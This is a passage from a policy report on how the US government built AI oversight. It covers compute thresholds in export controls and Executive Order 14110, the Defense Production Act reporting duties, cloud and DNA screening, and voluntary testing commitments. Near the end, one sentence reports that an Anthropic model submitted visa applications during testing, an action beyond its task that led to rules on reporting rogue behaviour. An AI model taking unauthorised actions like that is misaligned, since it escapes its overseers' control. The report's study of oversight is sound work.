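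The best reply is that a government willing to act could collect reports from AI developers and still not know which result should make it step in. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) recommends that governments require developers to report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their hardware stocks, so that officials know when to restrain development. But it also describes work on threat models, which are detailed accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, as "nascent", and warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

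The advocate's argument and this reply conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different instruments. A reporting duty can work without a valid test of danger, and the US government has had a written design for such a duty since October 2023. The lack of a design therefore can't explain why that duty was absent after President Trump revoked the executive order containing it. A rule that halts dangerous development does need a valid test of danger. The advocate accepted that more research is right for open questions, and how to build that test is one of them. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark were already asking governments to fund better ways of measuring AI.

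## Whether compute thresholds came from export controls

Officials were restricting computer exports by speed decades before they worried about AI models. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which limited the performance of computers that companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. Fast computers help engineers simulate nuclear explosions, among other military uses. By the 1990s, American officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. They calculated this rating from the hardware's specifications, without timing real programs, and adjusted it for the number of bits in each operation, so that a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of a 64-bit one.

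The limits went out of date quickly. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before sending a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to any of about fifty countries, including China and Russia. As ordinary commercial computers reached the limit, presidents raised it several times, to 190,000 by early 2002.

By 2022, the US government had long experience of writing limits on computing power into its rules and revising them. The best-known threshold in Executive Order 14110, 10²⁶ operations, measures the total computation used to train a model, whereas the older limits measured how fast a machine could run. The order still resembles the earlier rules in that it set limits in operations and had them applied by the Commerce Department, which runs most controls on commercial exports.

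### The rule of 7 October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) tightened its controls on sales of advanced chips to China almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. It cited China's use of AI and supercomputers to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. In 2015, the bureau had already restricted sales to the Chinese institutions behind two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, because it believed the machines were helping with work on nuclear explosives.

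Under the new rule, exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips, apart from ordinary working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800.

Multiplying speed by bit length puts chips that work at different levels of precision on one scale. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Exporters had to use the chip's theoretical maximum speed and, if it could work at several bit lengths, the bit length that gave the highest score.

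Nvidia's A100, which many developers were using to train AI models, met both conditions of the test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives its speed as 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4 percent above the limit. Nvidia advertised exactly 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's links to other chips, which met the transfer-rate condition. This close fit suggests that officials designed the test to cover the A100. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, which the test did not cover. The bureau dropped the transfer-rate condition in October 2023.

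The rule also restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers, whether or not the parts were advanced AI chips. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop here is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. The volume limit, equal to a cube about ten and a half metres on each side, was presumably meant to distinguish a single large machine from computers scattered across a site.

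Some much older limits remained in force. The same document refers exporters to a separate licence requirement for microprocessors that perform at least 5 billion floating-point operations per second. The A100 performs more than 60,000 times that many, though at lower precision.

### The numbers in the 2023 order

The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14110 contains three triggers for reports, which applied until the Commerce Department defined its own:

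- For most models, more than 10²⁶ operations in training.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10²³ operations.
- For computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

A cluster at the 10²⁰ limit would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11.6 days at full speed, or in about 33 days at a more realistic 35 percent of that speed. The cluster trigger therefore covers sites where a company could train a reportable model in about a month. The same cluster would pass the biological trigger in under 17 minutes at full speed, or in about 48 minutes at 35 percent.

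A training run of 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million at the time. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark based his estimate on Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, which performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Assuming 40 percent efficiency and a price of $2 per chip-hour, he calculated that the run would take nearly 35 million chip-hours and cost about $69 million, or $104 million after adding 50 percent for bugs and failed attempts. At the chip speed Clark used, a cluster of 50,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁰ trigger. In April 2023 Muehlhauser had suggested setting a threshold at the amount of computation $1 billion could buy, so the order's threshold was about a tenth of his.

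CIO Dive and an Associated Press story on KSL, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), both mistakenly gave 10²⁶ as a number of operations per second instead of a total number of operations. A machine that fast would be a million times as fast as the order's threshold for computing clusters.

### What the drafters could borrow

| Feature | Export rule of October 2022 | Order of October 2023 |
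| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of a large machine | 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits | 100,000 petaflops at any bit length |
| Where the machine is | Within 41,600 cubic feet | In one data centre, with fast networking |
| Total operations in training | No limit | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data |
| What triggers the duty | Sending goods to China | Developing a model or acquiring a cluster |
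| Who has the duty | Exporters | Developers and cluster owners |
| What they must do | Get a licence | Report to the government |

The resemblance is closest for clusters. The export rule refers to a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" and the order to a "theoretical maximum computing capacity". Both measure the speed of a machine in one place, and the order's cluster trigger and the export rule's chip test both depend partly on how fast the parts exchange data. Someone drafting the order could have taken most of the cluster trigger from the October 2022 rule.

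If the order's drafters started from the export rule, they simplified it by leaving out the weighting by bit length. Under the order, an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 64-bit one, although it demands much less of the hardware. The order's cluster limit is 1,000 times the 64-bit supercomputer limit in plain operations per second, but only 250 times that limit if the cluster works at 16 bits and one applies the export rule's weighting.

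The 2022 rule has no counterpart to the training compute threshold for models. An exporter can classify a chip from the manufacturer's brochure, because its maximum speed is a property of the product. The total number of operations in a training run depends on how many chips a developer uses, for how long and how efficiently, and only the developer's own records show this reliably. Export controls also apply when someone wants to ship something, whereas a company can train a model for months without sending anything to anyone. The practice of counting the total operations in a training run came from AI research.

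The 2023 order set the first compute threshold for training, and a law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, calls it "the first living example of a compute threshold". This report also counts limits on computing capacity as compute thresholds, and those are decades older.

One part of the order falls between the two traditions. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. A foreign company that rents chips gets much of the benefit of importing them without any chip crossing a border. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty would apply only when a model exceeded 10²⁶ operations and the cluster also met the 10²⁰ trigger. The legal framework for the cloud provision predated ChatGPT by almost two years. The order relied on definitions of cloud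 services and foreign persons from an executive order against foreign hackers, which President Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office.

### Who chose 10²⁶

Jeff Alstott (2023) suggested the number to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before President Biden signed the order. In his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, he described it as "several times larger than any AI system made before". Alstott worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and had earlier served on the National Security Council and in the White House science office.

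If the order's drafters took 10²⁶ from Alstott, they attached it to a milder duty than he proposed. He wanted developers above 10²⁶ to protect their models from theft and undergo independent assessments, after which the government could hold back a model that was not safe enough. He listed compulsory reports separately, for clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. If those chips were H100s at the speed Clark assumes, 10,000 of them would have a fifth of the capacity set by the order's cluster threshold.

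Some evidence suggests that compute thresholds came from export controls. In a Senate Commerce Committee letter to RAND (2024), the committee's senior Republican, Ted Cruz, cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on the section with the reporting duty. Politico said these staff included a senior information scientist, which was Alstott's title. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was hostile to the order. He overstated the match when he wrote that it captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, since the reporting duty gave officials no power to hold back an unsafe model.

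Officials also explained the number to reporters. In TIME's *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023), Paul Scharre of the think tank Center for a New American Security relayed an official's remark at a briefing that the White House had chosen a level that would miss current models but probably catch the next generation of leading ones. The research organisation Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 had used about a fifth of 10²⁶ operations, and that training compute had been doubling every six months. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about fourteen months. An official also told MeriTalk that the duty would not catch systems "trained by graduate students or even professors".

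According to this account, the White House chose the 10²⁶ threshold based on the size of existing AI models and a wish to spare small developers. An export limit is not among the reasons given. The thresholds in the October 2022 chip test, by contrast, matched a chip already on sale.

There were, however, personal links between the chip controls and the order. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a senior White House official from March 2021 to June 2022, hired Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy. Buchanan then became one of the main architects of the chip controls. Matheny later led RAND, including when its staff sent the White House their drafts. These links do not show that any particular wording carried over from the controls to the order.

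These connections also complicate the advocates' testimony that no usable proposals existed, because from 2021 the White House employed people from the same small field. Matheny and Buchanan had come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre then funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser's employer. The Washington Examiner presents the funding as a possible conflict of interest, but notes that it does not show that donors dictated anyone's views. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

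The link between compute thresholds and export controls is therefore inferred from shared wording, a shared department and personal links. The evidence that the thresholds came from export controls is fairly strong for the cluster trigger and weak for the 10²⁶-operation threshold.

### Whether officials could have written it in 2020

Information comparable to what the drafters used in 2023 was available three years earlier. In 2018, OpenAI researchers published estimates of the training compute of leading AI systems and how fast it was growing. In January 2020, another group at the company published scaling laws for language models, which are equations that relate a model's training compute, data and number of parameters to its loss, a measure of the errors in its predictions. OpenAI's May 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 gave the model's total training compute, roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

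In the summer of 2020, an official following the reasoning that Alstott and the White House later used could have set a limit several times above the largest language model. That would have been about 10²⁴ operations, or three times the training compute of GPT-3. Heim and Koessler report that the training compute of leading models has grown about fourfold a year. A limit rising at that pace from May 2020 would have reached about 10²⁶ by the end of October 2023. The two limits would have differed by a factor of a hundred, but the duty, unit and counting method could have been the same, so in Hall's terms 10²⁶ is a setting.

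There were reasonable grounds for doubt in 2020. Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that while developing GPT-3, OpenAI found that smaller models could hardly add or multiply, and that the ability appeared rather abruptly at around 2 × 10²² operations. A sceptic could have replied that doing arithmetic is a long way from building weapons. Growth in compute might also have stopped. The same article cites a 2018 estimate that developers could keep up the trend for between 3.5 and 10 years, the low end of which was around 2022.

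But the 2023 order also rested on a forecast, since officials deliberately set the limit above every existing model. Brundage and colleagues complained in 2020 that laboratories had no standard way to report computation, and Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that there still wasn't one. They think the exact method is not critical when the totals grow fourfold a year, because a counting error of, say, 30 percent would equal only a few months of growth. The White House went ahead without a standard, and an earlier administration could have done the same.

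No one had drafted the rule, though. In 2018, Hwang had pointed to hardware as a place to apply controls, but had not suggested a numerical limit. Drafting the rule would probably have taken weeks for people who knew both the research and how the Commerce Department writes technical limits, but in 2020 few people did.

### The number moves into export law

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, export officials borrowed the order's compute threshold. The law firm Mintz (2025) describes a new Commerce Department rule that required a licence to export the weights of advanced AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would review applications with a presumption of denial. The rule exempted models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, on the grounds that the best of these were less powerful than the best closed models.

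Model weights are files that can be copied abroad and used without repeating the training, so they were an obvious target for controls meant to keep advanced AI from rivals. The bureau's usual measures of hardware, such as speed, don't apply to files, so it used the training-compute total from the 2023 order to decide which weights to restrict. Officials would hardly have needed a measure from a domestic reporting duty if export law had already contained a suitable one for trained models.

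On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Trump had already revoked the 2023 order. The 10²⁶ figure outlasted both in state laws. European legislators had chosen 10²⁵ for a related purpose.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Fast chips and long training runs are not dangerous in themselves, so rules that target them use compute as a proxy for a model's abilities, and those abilities as a proxy for the harm the model might do or help someone do. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, disputed both steps in a July 2024 paper. KSL reports that she found "no clear scientific support" for the use of such metrics and called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate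 risk".

Progress in software is the best reason to think she may be right. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports an estimate that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. After three years, or four doublings, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with about 6 × 10²⁴, far below the trigger. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run, such as further training on examples of good answers, can add as much ability as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. They still recommend counting only the main run, partly because the later stages usually took about 1 percent as much compute. That reason has become weaker as developers have used more compute in the later stages.

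A fixed number may also give companies a reason to stay below it, as the A800 did in hardware. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned in TIME that developers might aim for the same performance with less compute, particularly if they feared that reports would expose trade secrets. The incentive is weaker for AI models, because filing a report is a much smaller burden for a developer than a refused licence is for an exporter, and avoiding it would usually not be worth giving up a better model.

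Heim and Koessler concede that compute is "only a crude proxy" for abilities and an even cruder one for risk. They defend it as a first filter that officials can use to decide which models to examine, leaving the choice of safety measures to later tests. Unlike better measures of danger, compute can be known before training begins. It is also easy to calculate, and it rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold excludes universities and small companies. LawAI adds that since any threshold will become obsolete, lawmakers should make it quick and easy to update. The 2023 order required the Commerce Department to revise its criteria regularly.

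This reply works well for a reporting duty when a harmless model passes 10²⁶, because its developer only sends in some unnecessary information. It works less well when a dangerous model stays below the limit, because the filter doesn't flag it to officials. Frequent updates to the threshold help only partly. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, whereas cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because it brings more small developers above the limit.

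The threshold for biological models has the weakest basis. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models and depend more on data quality, so Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold suits them. Researchers had published little on scaling laws for these tools. A limit of 10²³ operations might also eventually cover many laboratories, though only one model had apparently reached it by July 2024.

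Under the order, each company calculated its own total, so officials also have to decide how far to trust the reported figures. Heim and Koessler argue that cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer used without revealing how it trained the model. The separate reports on clusters allow a rougher check. A cluster at the 10²⁰ limit that runs for 90 days at 35 percent of its maximum performs about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If its owner reported no model above 10²⁶, officials could ask how the cluster had been used. The owner might legitimately have trained several smaller models or run a chatbot with many users, but the arithmetic could not confirm such an explanation.

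### The four requirements on 30 November 2022

- Legal power: the export rules reached goods, software and technology bound for foreign users, and some help that Americans gave to foreign weapons programmes. They gave officials no general right to information about a model that an American company trained and kept at home. For that the White House turned to the Defense Production Act. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who attended the same briefing as Scharre, told TIME that President Biden had asked his team to find every lever and pull them all.
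- Written design: the bureau had published a definition of a supercomputer that needed only modest changes to become the cluster trigger. For training runs there was no official text, and even the outside proposals of 2018 to 2021 stopped short of a number.
- Technical means: developers could count operations, researchers could estimate the totals from published papers, and the unit was the same one that the government used in 2023. A reporting duty therefore had the technical means it needed well before the cutoff.
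- Staff and money: the bureau already had engineers who could judge claims about computing speed, and it expected its new chip controls to bring in 1,600 extra licence applications a year. Reports from the handful of companies able to spend $100 million on a training run would have added little to that. But nobody had given the staff this task. Kaushik told TIME that an AI order of 2019 had lacked support from senior officials and that only one department, Health and Human Services, had carried it out properly, whereas the 2023 order had the backing of the president's own office.

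## Whether old emergency powers could compel AI developers to report

In an executive order, the president instructs federal agencies. *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that such an order can bind a private company only if the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power. For models that stayed in the United States, the White House relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed soon after the Korean War began.

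The Defense Production Act has three parts still in use. Title I lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other work. Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including one to demand information. The reporting duty for AI developers depended on Title VII.

### From the order to the questionnaire

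The demand for reports passed from Congress to the companies in four steps, which the Commerce Department later set out in the Federal Register (2024):

1. Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when this helps to administer the Act. Congress specified that the power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.
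2. In 2012, President Obama delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security.
3. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 told the department to start requiring reports within 90 days.
4. On 26 January 2024, the 88th day, the bureau issued a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing or planning such models.

The order required developers to report their training plans and how they protected training from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how the weights were secured, what their red teams had found and what they had done about it. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The developers' duty also covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a powerful model, so it could begin before training did.

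Wilfully refusing to answer a section 705 demand is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The section also lets officials inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but the order called for neither.

### How routine such demands were

The bureau had been sending compulsory questionnaires to industry for years at the request of the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies that wanted to know whether American companies could supply them. Most of the surveys covered employment, suppliers, finances, production and research, and some included questions specific to the industry.

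In January 2010 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a study of counterfeit electronics in the defence supply chain, based on answers from 387 companies and organisations. In 2011 it required telecommunications companies to list the foreign-made equipment and software in their networks, because officials feared Chinese spying. It has also used section 705 to question makers of drug ingredients.

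The telecommunications survey is the closest precedent for the AI order because officials used it mainly to look for a security risk in commercial networks, and only secondarily to assess production capacity. Compulsory questionnaires about technology risks were therefore not new in 2023. But each of these surveys studied an industry at a single point in time, whereas the AI order required information "on an ongoing basis", including on whether a product could help someone build a biological weapon.

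The Act's better-known uses went further than requiring companies to report information. The Clinton and Bush administrations used it to keep electricity and natural gas flowing to California utilities during an energy crisis. President Trump used Title I in 2020 to have General Motors and other companies make ventilators, and President Biden used the Act in 2022 to speed up baby formula production. The AI order did not require any company to produce anything or to change which customers it served first.

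### The dispute over national defence

The most detailed criticism of the order's legal basis is *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief by law student Ashley Mehra for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Mehra accepted that section 705 is broadly worded. But the section allows officials to gather information only for the purposes of the Act, which she argued concern the supply of goods and services for national defence. AI was not in short supply. In her view, the order dealt with speculative dangers and general social harms, and collected information mainly to prepare for future regulation.

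Part of this argument relies on the wrong passages. Mehra quotes the order's opening statements of purpose and principle to show its motives. Those statements mention discrimination, lost jobs and the labelling of AI content, but they impose no duty to report. Section 4.2, which does impose that duty, gives a narrower reason: "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. The word "availability" suggests that the drafters knew the Act was about supply.

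The bureau gave the fullest official defence in its 2024 proposal. It argued that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and that other countries are trying to build the most capable ones into their armed forces. It concluded that the government needs to know how many American companies are developing such models and whether military suppliers can rely on them, because a model that behaves unpredictably, or that an enemy can manipulate, could cause deadly accidents.

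These reasons fit a study of industrial capacity fairly well, but the bureau's last reason is a weaker fit. The bureau wanted test results on biological weapons and self-replication partly to learn whether "investments in the defense industrial base" were needed. An official who learned that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus would surely want to do more than review defence investment.

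The bureau might have done better to use another part of the Act. In the Federal Register, it quotes the first sentence of the Act's definition of national defence, which covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space, but omits the second, which adds emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Emergency preparedness includes steps to limit the effects of a hazard on civilians, and by Mehra's account a hazard can be "an accidental or man-caused event". A pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help would fit those words, with no need to show a link to the defence industry. Mehra reads them more narrowly, as covering events like industrial accidents, sabotage and military attacks.

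The definition of national defense is this broad because Congress kept adding to it. In 1950 it covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have used the Act under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". That may be a good reason to repeal the additions, but a judge would have to apply the definition Congress enacted.

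Mehra also suggested that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of vast economic or political significance. The doctrine would be a serious obstacle to a licensing system but is a weaker objection to a questionnaire. She had no figure for the cost of the reports. The bureau estimated that the companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on them, or $2.5 million even at $500 an hour.

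She also thought that courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. So she objected as much to the order's reasons as to compulsory reporting itself, and a future administration could give better reasons. No court appears to have ruled on the matter before President Trump revoked the order.

The survey of January 2024 had a fairly strong legal basis because the Act expressly allows industry studies and the bureau had done many. The continuing duty to report was more open to challenge. The words "require such reports" do not limit how often officials may ask, but the longer the reports continue and the more they concern public safety, the less they resemble a study of industrial capacity.

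### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024, the bureau published a proposed rule that would have replaced the single survey with quarterly reports. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a law firm's blog post, describes the reporting duty as a "mandatory industrial base survey". The bureau proposed adding it to the existing regulations for such surveys.

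The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone in the United States, if they passed the order's thresholds or planned to within six months. The bureau expected this to cover between zero and 15 companies, all large. The bureau changed the threshold for computing clusters slightly, requiring faster networking but no longer requiring all the machines to be in one data centre. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data.

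Reporting would have worked as follows:

- By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, a company would email the bureau about any qualifying training run or cluster, including plans for the next six months.
- The bureau would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
- The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one, though it could ask for more time to clarify.
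- A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The questions would cover training, model weights and red-team results, as the order required. The bureau added a fourth topic, which included any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". It attributed all four topics to the order, but section 4.2 lists only three. The addition would have let officials ask about dangers nobody had foreseen in 2023. It would also have supported the critics' claim that an industry survey was turning into general oversight.

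The bureau invited comments until 11 October on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information that it called "extremely sensitive". Storage mattered because a description of how a leading developer protects its model weights would be valuable to a spy, and one office would hold several of them. Section 705 forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. This protects trade secrets but would also prevent outside researchers from checking what the companies reported.

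Critics of the order also objected to the burden of reporting. Mehra warned that disclosures would require specialised staff and could delay products, which would help competitors such as China. The bureau estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies split that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The true figure could be several times higher and still matter little to a company that spends $100 million on a training run.

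The rule was still a proposal when the order it implemented ended. By then the bureau had collected one round of answers through the survey, which did not require a new regulation.

### The Pentagon's threat in 2026

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Act to make the AI developer Anthropic allow unrestricted military use of its Claude models, a very different purpose from requiring reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until that Friday to agree. Anthropic refused to let the military use the models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that officials also threatened to cancel the company's contract and label it a supply chain risk.

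*Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) excerpts an analysis by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Act. President Biden had used only the power to gather information, so Rozenshtein called the threat "an enormous escalation". He added that Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI, but did not make every demand lawful. A demand to supply Claude without the contract's usage limits would raise different legal questions from a demand to retrain the model without its safety restrictions.

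Joel Dodge, an industrial policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no government had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The dispute did not test whether the Act could be used in these ways. On the Friday of the deadline, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, according to BusinessToday's *Trump vs Anthropic*.

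Mehra had warned that Biden's order set a "problematic precedent", and events supported that warning. The administration that revoked the reporting duty was willing to claim a stronger power under the same Act and use it to remove a developer's safety restrictions.

The Act is old, but Congress has to renew most of it periodically. Congress let it lapse in 1990, so it was not in force during the Gulf War. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, Thea Rozman Kendler (2024), the Commerce official who later signed the proposed AI rule, referred to the department's "non-permanent" authorities under Titles I and VII. Most of the Act's powers expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April to extend them for five years. Its bill would widen the definition of national defence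 but limit the priority powers in Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That limit would make a threat like Hegseth's harder to carry out.

In the autumn of 2026, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, a new federal task force told developers to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says that the task force was to consider how existing liability laws might apply. The law firm also expected the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to compel documents and executives' testimony in an investigation of several AI companies. The US government can therefore demand answers from a developer under at least one old law besides the Defense Production Act, although the commission must suspect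 an unfair or deceptive practice before it can investigate.

### Cloud customers and synthetic DNA

The order's rules for cloud companies relied on another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. This law lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. President Obama declared such an emergency over cyber attacks in April 2015. In January 2021, President Trump used that emergency to issue Executive Order 13984, an order against foreign hackers that required American cloud companies to check the identities of their foreign customers.

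The 2023 order reused the existing statute, emergency and idea of identity checks. It added a duty to report foreign customers' large training runs and extended the checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services. A reseller would have to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses. According to the Federal Register text, the American company would have to stop a reseller from offering its service if the reseller did not report training runs. These rules did not apply to domestic customers, who were outside the statute, but the general reporting duty still covered anyone in the United States who trained a large enough model.

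The history of these checks is evidence that officials already had the tools they needed. Trump's order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules. The department asked for public comments in September 2021 but proposed the rules only in January 2024, three months after Biden's order. Throughout that time it had the legal power and a written instruction to act, and it was not waiting for a scientific discovery. Objections from cloud companies may explain some of the delay, but the timing suggests that the new order made the work a priority.

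DNA screening had a longer history. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. In October 2010, the US health department published guidance on how to do this. The guidance was voluntary, so a customer turned away by one company could try another that did not screen.

The 2023 order kept the existing screening method and added a financial incentive. It directed the White House science office to write a screening framework and agencies that fund biological research to make grant recipients buy only from suppliers that follow it. This needed no new statute because agencies routinely attach conditions to grants. The order did not cover private buyers without federal funding, who could include the people the government most wanted to stop. Officials could have imposed the same condition in 2011,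 and AI gave them a new reason to do so.

### The four requirements for compulsory reports

- Legal power: section 705 was in force on 30 November 2022, and the bureau was already using it. The doubt about continuing safety reports was the same in 2021 as in 2023. Biden signed the order without any new statute or court ruling to settle it.
- Written design: the bureau had regulations, standard questions and confidentiality rules for surveys, but no questions about dangerous AI. Specialists disagreed about the Act's usefulness. A month after Fischer and colleagues had struggled to see a use for it in AI, CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that its application to AI "can be substantial". The paper discussed Title VII as well as the powers over production. An official who wanted to use the Act thus had somewhere to start, but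 still had to write the questions.
- Technical means: a survey asks companies for what they already know, including the results of their own tests, so officials did not need a test themselves. Answers in 2021 would have said less about dangerous abilities, because developers were doing less of this testing, but they could have covered training plans, computing clusters and security just as well.
- Staff and money: the bureau's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security was the contact for the AI rule, and the bureau planned to collect the reports under an existing paperwork approval for its industry surveys. Fifteen companies reporting four times a year would send it 60 notices. Judging the red-team results would take experts whom the office probably lacked, but sending the first questionnaire took it less than three months.

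## Voluntary commitments and testing before release

A government can ask AI companies for voluntary commitments without the statute it would need to make them report. Voluntary agreements are therefore the hardest case for the lack-of-levers explanation, which can hold here only if companies would have refused or nobody could yet have tested their models usefully.

### What the companies promised

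Seven companies made voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their eight promises ranged from protecting model weights to marking AI-generated images and sound. The first was to carry out "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" (quoted in Digital Watch, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*), meaning that company staff and outside experts would look for dangers. These included help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, autonomous control of other systems, and harm to society, as summarised in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

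The commitments did not define what would count as keeping this promise. They set no minimum amount of testing and no level of danger that would stop a release. PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report, noted that they also didn't say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The text of the commitments, archived by AGORA, acknowledges that evaluating models was still an open area of science.

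The July text was also narrow in scope. Where it mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time. Its examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. The promise to test therefore applied to none of the models that people were already using. A company some way behind its rivals could also read the text as exempting its next model. The September version removed that exemption by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best one. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

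### The testing plan at Bletchley

Under the White House commitments of July 2023, companies were to test their own models and choose their own outside experts. Governments took on a role in testing on 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and leading developers, including Mistral and xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments. It does not list China, which had agreed to the summit's declaration the day before.

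The participants agreed that models should be tested for harmful capabilities before and after deployment, and governments accepted a role in seeing that external tests took place. A UK Government press release presented this as a move away from relying solely on companies to judge whether their models were safe. But the participants' statement did not oblige developers to hand over their models, or specify how much access testers would have, how long before release they would get it, or what would happen after a bad result.

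The British institute's first milestone was to build its evaluation process in time for the next generation of models, some of which would appear in 2024. The government had obtained the companies' agreement before it had the tests. This supports the view that technical means were scarce, but it also shows that a government can reach an agreement before developing the tests.

### Testing before ChatGPT

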